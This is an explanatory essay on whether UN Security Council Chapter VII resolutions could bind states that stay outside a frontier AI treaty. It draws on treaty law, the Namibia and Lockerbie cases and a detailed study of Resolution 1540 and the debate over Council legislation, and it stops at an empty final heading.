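# UN Security Council mandates under Chapter VII as a way to bind states outside an AI agreement

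## How the Security Council binds states that never signed a treaty

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, lets the Security Council respond to a threat to the peace by imposing binding measures on states, from trade embargoes to military force. The Council has fifteen members, but its decisions bind every member of the UN, including governments that had no vote on them. A treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, so Chapter VII is one possible way to bind the others.

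An AI agreement would share that weakness. The term here means a proposed treaty in which states would accept limits on, or oversight of, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). A government that did not sign could lawfully keep allowing work that the signatories had given up.

### The consent rule and the holdouts it protects

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets out how treaties operate, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party, without its consent. If the parties want to place a duty on a third state, Article 35 requires that state to accept it expressly and in writing. The parties also cannot force a state to sign, because Article 52 voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

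*Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a legal commentary, traces the rule that treaties do not bind states without their consent to the sovereignty and independence of states, and notes that it is not absolute. The main exception is custom. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty rule can bind non-parties once states recognise it as customary law. This is probably little help with frontier AI, because custom depends on settled state practice, which has had hardly any time to develop.

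Many treaties, such as a convention on recognising university degrees, lose little if a dozen countries stay out. An agreement to limit frontier AI is more fragile if the danger could come from a single system trained anywhere, and its members' restraint might even give an advantage to whoever stays out. Non-membership is also normal in AI governance. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a count by the UN's AI Advisory Body, which found that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of the most prominent international AI governance efforts, while more than a hundred states belonged to none. Most of those hundred presumably have no frontier developer to restrain, but their absence would start to matter if a developer moved there.

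A holdout is a state that declines to join an agreement, or leaves it, and continues the activity the agreement restricts. People also use the word loosely for companies, whose legal position differs from that of states.

A state that never joins a treaty has no obligations under it. If the state has signed but not ratified, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state can end that duty by announcing that it does not intend to become a party.

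A state that has joined a treaty may withdraw on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Once the withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from further performance. Under Article 43, however, the state still owes any duty that international law imposes on it independently of the treaty, including a duty created by a binding Security Council decision.

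A state could also avoid stricter rules without leaving an AI agreement. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind an existing party that refuses to accept it. Suppose the agreement sets a compute threshold, so that a rule applies only to systems trained with more than a given amount of computation. If the parties lower the threshold as training methods improve, a member could reject the amendment and remain bound only by the original threshold.

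The treaty places duties on governments, and a private developer cannot join it. If the developer's own government has not joined either, the one authority with day-to-day power over the developer has no obligations under the treaty.

### Advance consent, and who gets to vote

The Security Council can bind states that never signed a treaty without breaking the consent rule, because every UN member has already consented to follow its decisions. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, the members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A state makes that promise once, when it joins, before it can know what the decisions will be. Article 24 adds that the Council acts on the members' behalf when it carries out its responsibility for peace and security. In the Vienna Convention's terms, a state that stays out of an AI agreement is a third state to that agreement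 but a party to the Charter.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats on the fifteen-member Council. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and a retiring member cannot be re-elected immediately. Under Article 27, a substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. Any permanent member can therefore veto a resolution by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. In practice, the Council does not treat an abstention as a veto, although the wording of Article 27 might suggest otherwise.

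A resolution needs nine votes as well as no veto. Even when all five permanent members vote in favor, four elected members must join them, and any seven members can block a draft by withholding their votes. Only procedural questions are exempt from the veto, and they also need nine votes.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, and under one paragraph on regional arrangements. No similar rule applies to Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto measures aimed at itself. A holdout without a seat on the Council has much less power. Under Article 31, it may take part in the discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that the matter specially affects its interests.

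### From a draft to a binding duty

Before the Council can use its main Chapter VII powers, it must determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, which leaves the Council wide discretion. Powell, in *The United Nations Security Council, terrorism and the rule of law*, points to two resolutions that rest on general, continuing dangers. Resolution 1373 (2001), which followed the attacks of 11 September, treats such attacks in general as threats to peace and security, and Resolution 1540 (2004) does the same for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Lawyers dispute how far the Council may extend this approach, but the two precedents make it hard to argue that only a war or an invasion can justify an Article 39 finding.

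Determining that a threat exists does not by itself create a duty. Article 39 allows the Council to follow the determination with recommendations, which are not binding, or with decisions about measures. Before doing either, it may also use Article 40 to call for provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse.

The measures come in two grades. Article 41 covers those that don't involve armed force, such as cutting economic relations, transport and communications, in whole or in part, and breaking off diplomatic relations. Powell gives the arms embargo of November 1977 against apartheid South Africa as an example of a mandatory measure. The list in Article 41 is open-ended, since the measures "may include" those items, so an embargo on AI chips or a ban on renting out computing power would seem to fit easily.

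Article 42 allows the Council to use force, including demonstrations, blockades and other operations by air, sea or land. The Council does not have to try sanctions first, because it may act where it considers that they "would be inadequate" as well as where they have failed. It has no army of its own. Article 43 provides for special agreements under which members would make troops available, but states have never concluded one, and in practice the Council authorises willing governments to act.

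Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all of them or only some must act. Those members must act both directly and through the international agencies to which they belong. Article 2(5) bars all members, including a holdout's allies, from assisting a state against which the UN is taking preventive or enforcement action.

The International Court of Justice set out the scope of this duty in *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). South Africa had stayed in Namibia after the UN ended its mandate to govern the territory, and the Council asked the Court what legal consequences this had for other states. The Court held that UN members must comply with a Council decision, including members that are not on the Council and those that voted against the decision. It reasoned that a contrary ruling would deprive the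 Council of its essential functions.

States outside the UN are a partial exception, because Articles 24 and 25 do not bind them. The Court still thought it was for them to act in accordance with the Council's decisions on Namibia, because South Africa's presence there was illegal as against all states. UN membership is now nearly universal, so this gap matters little in practice. However, Article 6 allows the UN to expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles, and expelling a holdout would release it from its promise to carry out the Council's decisions.

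### When a Council decision collides with another treaty

A state outside the AI agreement, or one of its trading partners, may have commitments under other treaties that conflict with a Council decision. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over obligations under any other international agreement. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves this ranking by making its rules on successive treaties subject to Article 103.

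Libya tested the point before the International Court of Justice in *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992). A bomb had destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. A United States grand jury indicted two Libyans in November 1991, and the American and British governments demanded that Libya surrender them for trial. Libya relied on the Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation, which requires a state either to extradite a suspect or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Libya argued that it had done what the treaty required, because its law barred the extradition of nationals and its own authorities had opened an inquiry. On 3 March 1992 it began proceedings and asked the Court to order the United States not to coerce it while the case was pending.

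The hearings closed on 28 March. Three days later the Council adopted Resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the American and British requests and imposed air and arms sanctions. On 14 April the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. The Court's *Summaries of Judgments* reproduces the reasoning from the parallel order in Libya's case against the United Kingdom. The Court found that, as UN members, both states had a duty under Article 25 to carry out Council decisions, and that this duty extended, prima facie, to the decision in Resolution 748. Under Article 103, the duty prevailed over their obligations under other agreements, including the Montreal Convention.

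The qualifier "prima facie" matters because the Court was dealing with an urgent request and did not rule definitively on the resolution's legal effect. Even so, Libya had gone to court with an arguable treaty right, and a Council vote taken after the hearings left that right unprotected within two weeks.

Article 103 refers only to international agreements, not private contracts, but a resolution can cover both. In paragraph 7 of Resolution 748, the UN Security Council (1992) called on all states, including those outside the UN, to act strictly in accordance with the resolution despite any rights or duties under an international agreement, contract, licence or permit that predated 15 April 1992. A similar clause in an AI resolution could cover a chip order or cloud-computing contract that a developer in a holdout state had signed years before.

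### Telling a binding paragraph from an appeal

A single resolution often contains both binding paragraphs and appeals, and the verb usually shows which is which. "Decides" signals a binding paragraph, while "calls upon" signals an appeal. In Resolution 1373, which uses both, Powell reads the paragraphs in which the Council "decides" as obliging states to criminalise the funding of terrorism, freeze terrorist assets and deny terrorists safe haven. Powell reads a further set of measures under "calls upon" as not binding. The difference in wording is persuasive evidence here because the same drafters used both verbs in the same text.

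The guide is not a rule of law, though, and the Namibia case shows why. In Resolution 276 (1970) the Council declared South Africa's continued presence in the territory illegal, and it then called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that declaration. Some argued before the Court that such language was exhortatory and imposed no duty. The International Court of Justice answered with a test. Whether the Council has used its power to bind depends, case by case, on:

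- the terms of the resolution;
- the discussions that led to it;
- the Charter provisions it invokes;
- any other circumstances that help to establish its legal consequences.

The Court concluded that the "calls upon" paragraph was binding, partly because the preamble of an earlier resolution in the series referred to members' obligations under Article 25.

The Court also rejected the argument that only Chapter VII measures are binding. The judges noted that Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions in general and is outside Chapter VII, directly after Article 24. If it covered only enforcement measures, it would be superfluous, because Articles 48 and 49 already make those measures binding. The answer on the duties of UN members passed by 11 votes to 4, and an advisory opinion does not itself bind states. In practice, a state can rarely prove that it has no obligation under a resolution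 by pointing to a single verb in the text.

The dispute over Resolution 2728 in March 2024 shows how much room for disagreement this leaves. The resolution demanded an immediate ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan but did not invoke Chapter VII. The United States, which had let it pass by abstaining, described it as non-binding. Other states at the same Council meeting said it was binding, and Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, lists China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen among them. The Court's test gives no clear answer. "Demands" is stronger than "calls upon", and the absence of Chapter VII is not decisive after the Namibia opinion, but the Council's discussions also count under the test, and they were divided. No court has settled the question, so states can still defend either reading.

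If sponsors of an AI resolution wanted to impose a duty and avoid a later dispute over whether it was binding, they would determine in the preamble that a threat to the peace exists, state that the Council is acting under Chapter VII, and use "decides" for every obligation.

### The same sentence as an appeal and as a decision

An imaginary country, State A, has refused to join an AI agreement. It has large data centres, and a private developer there is preparing to train a system above the agreement's compute threshold. The members of the agreement want the Council to require all states to prevent anyone on their territory from training such a system without international inspection.

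In the first version the Council "calls upon" all states to do this. The resolution contains no threat determination and no mention of Chapter VII or Article 25, and its sponsors describe it in the debate as encouragement. Every element of the Namibia test then indicates that the resolution is not binding. State A's legal position is unchanged, and it may allow the training run. Other governments can criticise State A and restrict trade with it where their existing treaties allow it, but they must still comply with any trade agreement they have with State A. Article 103 does not override those agreements, because it gives priority to obligations under the Charter and this resolution creates none.

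In the second version, the Council determines that uninspected training above the threshold is a threat to the peace, acts under Chapter VII and "decides" that all states shall prevent it. Article 25 then requires State A to comply. If State A lets the run go ahead, it violates the Charter, and never having signed the AI agreement is no defence because its duty comes from the Charter. If State A had joined the agreement and then withdrawn, it would still be bound. If it had promised a neighbour unrestricted use of its data centres, its Charter duty would override that promise under Article 103.

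State A would probably fall back on Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Activity inside a data centre seems to qualify. The Article makes an exception for "enforcement measures under Chapter VII", but State A could argue that a general duty to regulate computing is not an enforcement measure. That argument has some force, but it loses most of it once the Council imposes sanctions under Article 41 for non-compliance, because those plainly fall within the exception. A stronger reply to State A is that a danger the Council has found to threaten international peace is no longer an essentially domestic matter.

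The decision would not make State A a party to the AI agreement, so State A would gain no vote in the agreement's institutions and no share of any benefits, and would owe only what the resolution spells out. It could not end the duty by giving notice, as it might with a treaty. Unless the resolution contains an expiry date, only the Council could lift the obligation, and a permanent member could veto that step just as it could have vetoed the original resolution. The resolution could also make a training run illegal without stopping it. The International Court of Justice observed of Namibia that declaring a situation illegal does not by itself put an end to it. If State A refused to comply, the Council would have to agree on sanctions or force under the same voting rule, unless the first resolution had already provided for them.

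### Why companies are reached through national law

State A's developer has not broken the Council's decision, even in the second version, because Article 25 binds UN members, not companies. State A must prevent the training, and to do so it has to impose a requirement that the company must obey, such as a licensing law, a criminal offence or an order to a data centre. Until it does, the developer may be acting lawfully under State A's law.

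The Council can also target private parties. Powell explains that under the system that began with Resolution 1267 (1999), a Council committee lists individuals and entities connected to the Taliban and, since a later resolution, to al-Qaeda. States must then freeze the listed parties' assets, bar listed people from entering or crossing their territory and prevent supplies of arms to those on the list. A similar list could name an AI developer. Governments would still have to carry out the measures. A bank, for example, freezes an account because the law of the country where it operates requires it to. If the developer's own government refused to act, other governments could still freeze the developer's foreign assets and turn away its engineers.

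National and regional courts may block the measures a state uses to carry out a mandate. Powell describes how the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's implementation of sanctions listings in *Kadi*, and how the UK Supreme Court annulled British measures in *Ahmed*. Critics of the lists argued that they threatened rights to a hearing, to judicial review and to property. An AI developer with good lawyers would surely bring a similar challenge. If it won in a domestic court, its host state would still have a duty to the UN, and the government would have to find another lawful way to comply.

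The leading AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China. Arab News called these countries the "two dominant players in AI development" in its September 2026 report on a Council meeting where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, gave briefings. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". These remarks are informal evidence of where the industry is centred, not a ranking. As permanent members, both countries could veto the decision that would bind State A, or one directed at themselves. The Council can therefore bind a holdout like State A only if the governments that host the leading developers allow it.

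## Resolution 1540 and its duties on every state

On 28 April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups and private smugglers. These duties have no end date. The legal scholar Asada compares rules the Council makes this way to a treaty that all UN members ratified instantly. Those members included India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The resolution is therefore the closest precedent for binding holdouts to an AI agreement, although it requires much less of them than the NPT would.

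### A gap in the weapons treaties

The NPT, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 mainly restrain governments. Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that their drafters wanted to stop weapons from spreading between states. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed article requiring its parties to pass laws against private acquisition and use, though the biological convention has a shorter clause. The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo used nerve agent in Tokyo in 1995, but governments did not put the problem on the international agenda until after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They began to worry about private sellers as well as buyers in 2003, when the nuclear supply network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan came to light.

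Amending the treaties would probably have taken years of negotiation, and holdouts would still have been free to ignore the result. The export control regimes are informal groups of supplier countries that coordinate their rules on sensitive goods. They could change their guidelines quickly but had few members. The Security Council could adopt a resolution quickly and apply it to every state.

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. He wanted it to call on all UN members to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their territory. In December the United States circulated a draft to the other permanent members. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the five discussed it for months before they opened the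 talks to the ten elected members.

Ahlström notes that the small circle of negotiators caused some consternation among the rest of the UN. At the request of some members, the Council held an open debate on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote, and about fifty governments spoke. Most agreed the subject was important, but most also had reservations about the Council making general rules for other states.

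### What the sponsors conceded and what they kept

In 2002 Spanish and American forces stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, then let it go because they had no legal ground to keep the cargo. The United States wanted the new resolution to authorise states to intercept and seize such weapons in transit, but Ahlström reports that the Council's members did not accept this. Paragraph 10 of the final text only "calls upon" states to cooperate against illicit trafficking, and only in ways consistent with international law. Resolution 1540 therefore gave navies no new power to board foreign ships on the high seas.

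India and Pakistan had a different worry, that other governments would use the resolution to press them into joining the NPT. *Law-Making by the Security Council in Areas of Counter-Terrorism* (Mirzaei Yengejeh, 2016) traces this worry through the records of the debate. The sponsors added wording to the preamble and paragraph 8 so that the references to treaty commitments covered only treaties "to which they are parties". The American delegate also told the Council that states outside a treaty "will not be forced, through this draft resolution, to adopt them". Mirzaei Yengejeh thinks the new wording and the assurance helped make the vote unanimous.

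The sponsors refused to drop the reference to Chapter VII. Several delegations argued it was unnecessary, because Council decisions bind UN members under Article 25 anyway. They feared it might later be used to justify sanctions or force against a state whose laws fell short of the resolution's requirements, and Pakistan pointed to the phrase "to combat by all means" in the draft. The United States replied that the draft was "not about enforcement". It said the reference was meant to make the requirements binding and to show how seriously the Council took the threat.

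Mexico and Egypt opposed a new committee to monitor the resolution, since UN and treaty bodies already did similar work. The sponsors kept the committee, with an initial term of no more than two years. To reassure doubters, France said each state would remain free to choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. That assurance probably made the vote easier, but it also weakened any common standard for judging what states did afterwards.

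All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1540. Pakistan, which held an elected seat, said at the vote that it shared the general view that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". India, which was not on the Council, had written the day before to reject any obligation under treaties it had not signed or ratified. It also rejected outside rules on matters for its Parliament if they conflicted with its constitution, national interests or sovereignty. The United Kingdom replied after the vote that the binding parts applied to every UN member, including the Council's permanent members.

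The British position is stronger in law, because India could not attach a reservation by letter to its Charter promise decades after making it. India had complained about being held to treaties it had not signed, but the final text created no duty to follow the NPT.

### What paragraphs 1 to 5 require

Resolution 1540, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), opens by identifying a threat to international peace and security. It then invokes Chapter VII and uses "decides" in each of its first five operative paragraphs, so the duties in them are clearly binding.

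A note to the resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities that the resolution covers. Motive does not matter. Ahlström explains that the definition takes in people who trade for profit as well as terrorist organisations. The test is whether a state has lawfully authorised the activity. A physicist in a government weapons laboratory is not a non-state actor while doing official work, but becomes one by selling the designs privately. (A developer with a government licence would escape an AI resolution that copied this definition.)

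Paragraph 1 forbids states to provide "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström reads this phrase as covering money, goods and technology as well as finished weapons.

Under paragraph 2, each state must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things. The laws must also cover attempts, complicity, assistance and financing. Some delegations complained that this paragraph would put their parliaments under an international obligation to pass a law whose terms they had never had the chance to approve.

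Paragraph 3 requires the most work. States must account for the weapons and related materials, keep them physically secure, and police their borders against trafficking and brokering. They must also control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, including the financing and transport services behind a sale. Their export laws must include end-user checks and penalties for violations. In 2006 the committee rejected the argument that a state with no sensitive goods is exempt, because traffickers could use an unregulated territory as a route.

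Resolution 1540 leaves important terms open. It requires laws and controls to be "appropriate" and "effective" but gives no criteria for either. "Related materials" covers goods under relevant treaties and "arrangements", but the resolution doesn't list which ones. Paragraph 6 only "calls upon" states to adopt a national control list, which tells customs officers what to look for. Governments therefore have wide discretion, and two could adopt very different laws and both claim to comply.

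Paragraph 4 creates the 1540 Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, to report on implementation. In the same sentence, the Council "decides" to create the committee but only "calls upon" states to submit a first report within six months. The softer verb suggests that reporting is not an obligation, although Reaching Critical Will describes it as one.

Under paragraph 5, no obligation in the resolution may be interpreted as conflicting with or altering the rights and obligations of parties to the NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The paragraph also preserves the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and of its chemical weapons counterpart. An NPT party can therefore still rely on its treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology. Without this clause, a government could have invoked Article 103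 of the Charter to argue that the Council's decision overrode the treaties. Mirzaei Yengejeh points out that the resolution does not specify which obligation would prevail if they did conflict.

### What India, Pakistan and Israel owe

Suppose a private engineering firm in Pakistan wants to sell parts for uranium centrifuges to a militant group abroad. Resolution 1540 requires Pakistan to have a law that makes the sale illegal, export controls that cover it and border checks that can catch the shipment. If Pakistani officials help the firm, Pakistan also breaks paragraph 1 of the resolution. India and Israel have the same duties, even though none of the three states has joined the NPT.

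Nothing in the resolution prevents the firm from also selling its parts to Pakistan's own weapons programme, since the programme works under the state's authority. Resolution 1540 does not require India, Pakistan or Israel to reduce its arsenal, stop adding to it, admit inspectors or join the NPT. Paragraph 3 comes closest to regulating the arsenals, because its duty to account for and protect weapons and materials seems to cover a government's own stocks. However, the government largely decides which measures are appropriate.

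A sale to another government's weapons programme is harder to classify. Paragraphs 1 and 2 do not cover it if the buyer acts under its own state's lawful authority. Paragraph 3 more broadly requires controls against proliferation, so Pakistan would at least need export controls that covered the sale. But the resolution does not list destinations to which a state must refuse exports. A government that deliberately approved the sale would plainly be acting against the purpose of paragraph 3, though another state might find it hard to identify the exact words the government had violated.

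Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor protects these three arsenals, as does the absence of any paragraph requiring the states that hold them to join the NPT. Paragraph 5 does not protect them, because it preserves the rights of NPT parties and none of the three states is a party. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council called upon states outside the NPT to join as countries without nuclear weapons, but did not require them to.

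India has since been more supportive of the resolution than its 2004 letter might suggest. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes a February 2026 course in which India and that office taught more than 20 officials from nine countries about Resolution 1540 and trade controls. But this part of the non-proliferation system does not restrict India's arsenal, so India's cooperation with it is weak evidence of how India would respond to a resolution that did.

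### Reports, assistance and renewals

Only 59 of the UN's 191 members submitted a first report by the deadline of 28 October 2004. The total reached 124 in December 2005 and 129 in April 2006. Ahlström notes that more than half of the countries that had still not reported were in Africa, and that small Pacific states made up another large group. But the countries that had reported accounted for the overwhelming majority of trade in the relevant goods.

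Mozambique's first report, which the committee's chair announced in a 2022 briefing published by the UN, brought the number of states that have reported to 185. A UN summary of an August 2025 Council meeting gives the same figure and counts eight states that have never reported. Some of the reports are very old. Liberia's most recent one dates from 2013, and UNODA staff discussed a revision with its officials at a workshop in April 2026.

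The committee's experts use the reports and other official information to fill in a matrix for each state, a table that lists the resolution's requirements beside the measures the state has in place. The matrix helps a government find gaps in its laws, but it does not lead to a public verdict on compliance. Ahlström found the committee's 2006 report similarly cautious, because it described general levels of implementation and did not identify what each country had failed to do.

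Many poorer states lack the staff and money to carry out the resolution. Paragraph 7 invites countries with the means to offer help, and the committee tries to match requests with donors. In August 2025 its chair reported that 24 states had made 33 requests for help and that 48 states had drawn up voluntary implementation plans. Costa Rica was preparing such a plan in April 2026, when more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended a workshop paid for by Germany.

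A state that does nothing faces no automatic penalty. The resolution provides for no sanctions, so the Council would need a new decision to impose any. The committee's experts have little power of their own. According to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, they have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted. They also may not tell it directly how best to carry out the resolution, so governments get no systematic advice on which of their gaps are the most dangerous.

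The Council has repeatedly extended the committee's mandate, for two years in 2006 and then, in 2011, until April 2021. Two short extensions followed to give the committee time to finish a delayed comprehensive review, according to a statement published by the UN. In November 2022, Resolution 2663 extended the mandate of the committee and its experts to 30 November 2032, according to *S/RES/2663*, a summary by the research group Security Council Report. These votes concerned only the committee and its staff, so if a permanent member vetoed the next renewal, every state would still have the duties in paragraphs 1 to 3, but the Council would have no dedicated body to follow up on them.

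### Laws on paper and laws in use

The committee's April 2006 report, which Ahlström analyses, breaks down the early record by type of measure. At the time, 129 of the UN's 191 members had reported.

| Measure reported by April 2006 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Some export controls on weapons-related items | 80 |
| Legal framework for border control of such items | 77 |
| Penalties linked to export control laws | 69 |
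| Control list covering chemical weapons items | 66 |
| Control list covering nuclear items | 61 |
| Control list covering biological weapons items | 59 |
| Control list covering means of delivery | 55 |
| Ban on non-state actors acquiring means of delivery | 36 |
| Controls on financial services linked to exports | 16 |
| Controls on transport services linked to exports | 9 |

States had done best on chemical weapons, probably because the Chemical Weapons Convention already required national laws and its secretariat had spent years pressing members to pass them. They had done far less where Resolution 1540 imposed new requirements, such as controls on finance and transport. This makes the resolution's own effect hard to measure, since a government could often fill in much of its report with laws it had passed for other reasons.

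Some of those laws did not satisfy the resolution. The committee found that some governments cited export controls as though they banned private weapons work, and others cited treaty laws aimed mainly at dealings between states. Accounting and protection rules often came from health or environmental laws that were not written to prevent theft. In some countries, border agencies had no specific authority over weapons-related goods.

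The figures are now twenty years old, and many more countries have legislated since. The committee completed a comprehensive review in 2022 that focused mainly on implementation by states, according to a statement by its chair published by the UN. In another UN statement, in August 2025, the chair reported significant progress but called full implementation a "long-term task". Regional records remain uneven. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, have enacted export control laws, although all eleven have had a duty to do so since 2004.

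Counts of laws are a poor measure of enforcement, which would show up in refused licences, seized shipments and prosecutions. Officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 warned that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer a sufficient measure of success. Even the officials whom governments name as contacts may not be able to help. The Stimson Center describes a survey that reached 105 of the 123 states with a contact point in 2020. Only 34 replied, and many had trouble with reporting or were unclear about their role. By March 2026, 157 states had named a contact, though the increase does not show that contacts are better able to help.

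### The committee in 2025 and 2026

The committee has lately struggled to organise its work. In 2025 the Council did not agree on chairs for its committees until 29 May, and the 1540 Committee then failed to agree on an annual work programme despite six revisions of the draft. According to the statement published by the UN, it did approve its first voluntary technical guide, on export controls, about two months before its chair reported to the Council in November. In 2011 the Council had asked the committee to consider preparing such a guide.

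In 2026 the 1540 committee had no chair. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that Council members treat the allocation of chairs as a package, so a dispute over one committee can block the rest. The 2026 dispute concerned the committee on Iran sanctions, which China and Russia say no longer exists. By July the Council had gone longer without chairs than in any year since 1979, when it began recording the appointments in the current way. Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reports that the ten elected members and the five countries due to join them protested jointly in August. The deadlock continued in mid-September, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

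Under a stopgap arrangement, when a committee has no chair, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency carries out the chair's most urgent duties. The United States therefore presented the 1540 Committee's annual report in March 2026. The United Kingdom, a vice-chair of the committee since 2011, drafted the work programme for 2026, and members adopted it after a single draft. A British diplomat told UNODA that the draft deliberately avoided areas that could have led to disagreement.

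One of those disputes concerns the committee's group of experts. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a March briefing, says the group has six members when it should have nine. The United States wants the committee to supervise the experts less closely. Russia wants them to remain under the committee's strict direction and accuses others of trying to expand the experts' activities beyond their mandate. The experts' proposals need the committee's approval under a procedure that lets any member object. In November 2025 the United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

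The committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027, and it asked governments to send updated information for their matrices by the end of May 2026. The British diplomat told UNODA that the timetable had to allow for vacancies among the experts and for the extra time translation would take because of UN staff cuts.

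## Whether the Council may legislate for all states

Lawyers call Resolution 1540 Council legislation because it imposes general duties on all states, without a time limit, instead of responding to a single crisis. Pakistan voted for it but insisted that the Council could not legislate for the world. If Pakistan was right, an AI mandate written the same way would exceed the Council's powers, and a state outside the AI agreement would have a legal argument for ignoring it.

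### What makes a resolution legislative

Hou's *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator* uses three tests for whether a resolution is legislation. Its obligations must be binding, abstract rather than tied to one set of facts, and general, applying to an open-ended range of addressees over time. The 1992 sanctions on Libya bound every state but were not legislation by these tests, because they dealt with one government's response to a bombing and would lose their purpose once Libya complied.

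Until 2001 the Council's binding measures stayed close to that pattern. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) lists the new tasks it took on in the 1990s, such as administering territories, setting up war crimes tribunals, drawing borders and deciding compensation. All were linked to a conflict in a particular place.

Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on 28 September 2001, names no country and has no end date. Many of its duties on terrorist funding came from a 1999 treaty, the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, notes that only four states were parties to that treaty when the Council acted. The resolution extended those duties to governments that had not ratified the treaty. The treaty now has 188 parties, which Musmeci credits to the resolution. A new AI agreement could also start with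 few parties, so Resolution 1373 is a closer parallel than Resolution 1540, which drew on long-established weapons treaties.

Hardly any government objected in 2001. The United States had written the draft and consulted only the other permanent members before circulating it, and the Council held no open debate before the vote. Musmeci thinks states stayed quiet because they had no chance to speak and the attacks of 11 September had created strong momentum. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they accepted that the Council may legislate for all states, and many of them rejected this idea when they debated Resolution 1540 in 2004.

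### Whether Chapter VII is only for particular crises

Matthew Happold, an international lawyer, argued in 2003 that Resolution 1373 was ultra vires, or beyond the Council's legal powers. Musmeci reports his view that the Charter is a constitution that gives each UN body its own role, and that the Council's role is "essentially reactive", which means it responds to situations while the General Assembly deals with general rules. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, another critic, accepted that the Council may override states' rights when it enforces peace in a particular case, but not that it may make law.

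Several governments made similar arguments about Resolution 1540. Indonesia and Iran said the Charter gave the Council no authority to act as a global legislature. India complained that the Council was assuming ever wider powers to legislate on behalf of other states. Pakistan argued that the danger of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction was not imminent and so did not justify using Chapter VII. Cuba was among those worried that the resolution might be used to justify force.

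In *The Security Council as World Legislature*, Talmon (2005) replies that the Council may treat an abstract danger as a threat to the peace, and that general rules let it act before a crisis occurs. His one condition is a "genuine link" between the measures and the maintenance of peace. The Charter's wording mostly supports him. Article 39 refers to measures to "maintain or restore" peace, and maintaining peace includes prevention. Article 41 gives examples of measures without limiting them to one country or a fixed period. Opponents can point out that Article 39 requires the "existence" of a threat, which fits a present danger better than a possible one, but the Council has always had wide discretion to decide whether a threat exists.

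The argument about the General Assembly is weaker than it looks. Articles 11 and 13 of the Charter let the Assembly consider general principles of cooperation and encourage the development of international law, but not impose rules on its members. If the Council cannot legislate either, no UN body can. Critics would accept that conclusion, since they think states should make such rules by treaty.

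Eric Rosand defended the two resolutions as innovative rather than unlawful. Musmeci points out that much of Rosand's case rests on practical need, and objects that a power can be useful without being lawful. This is a fair criticism of the argument from need, but it does not rebut Talmon's reading of the text.

### Whether general rules need fresh consent

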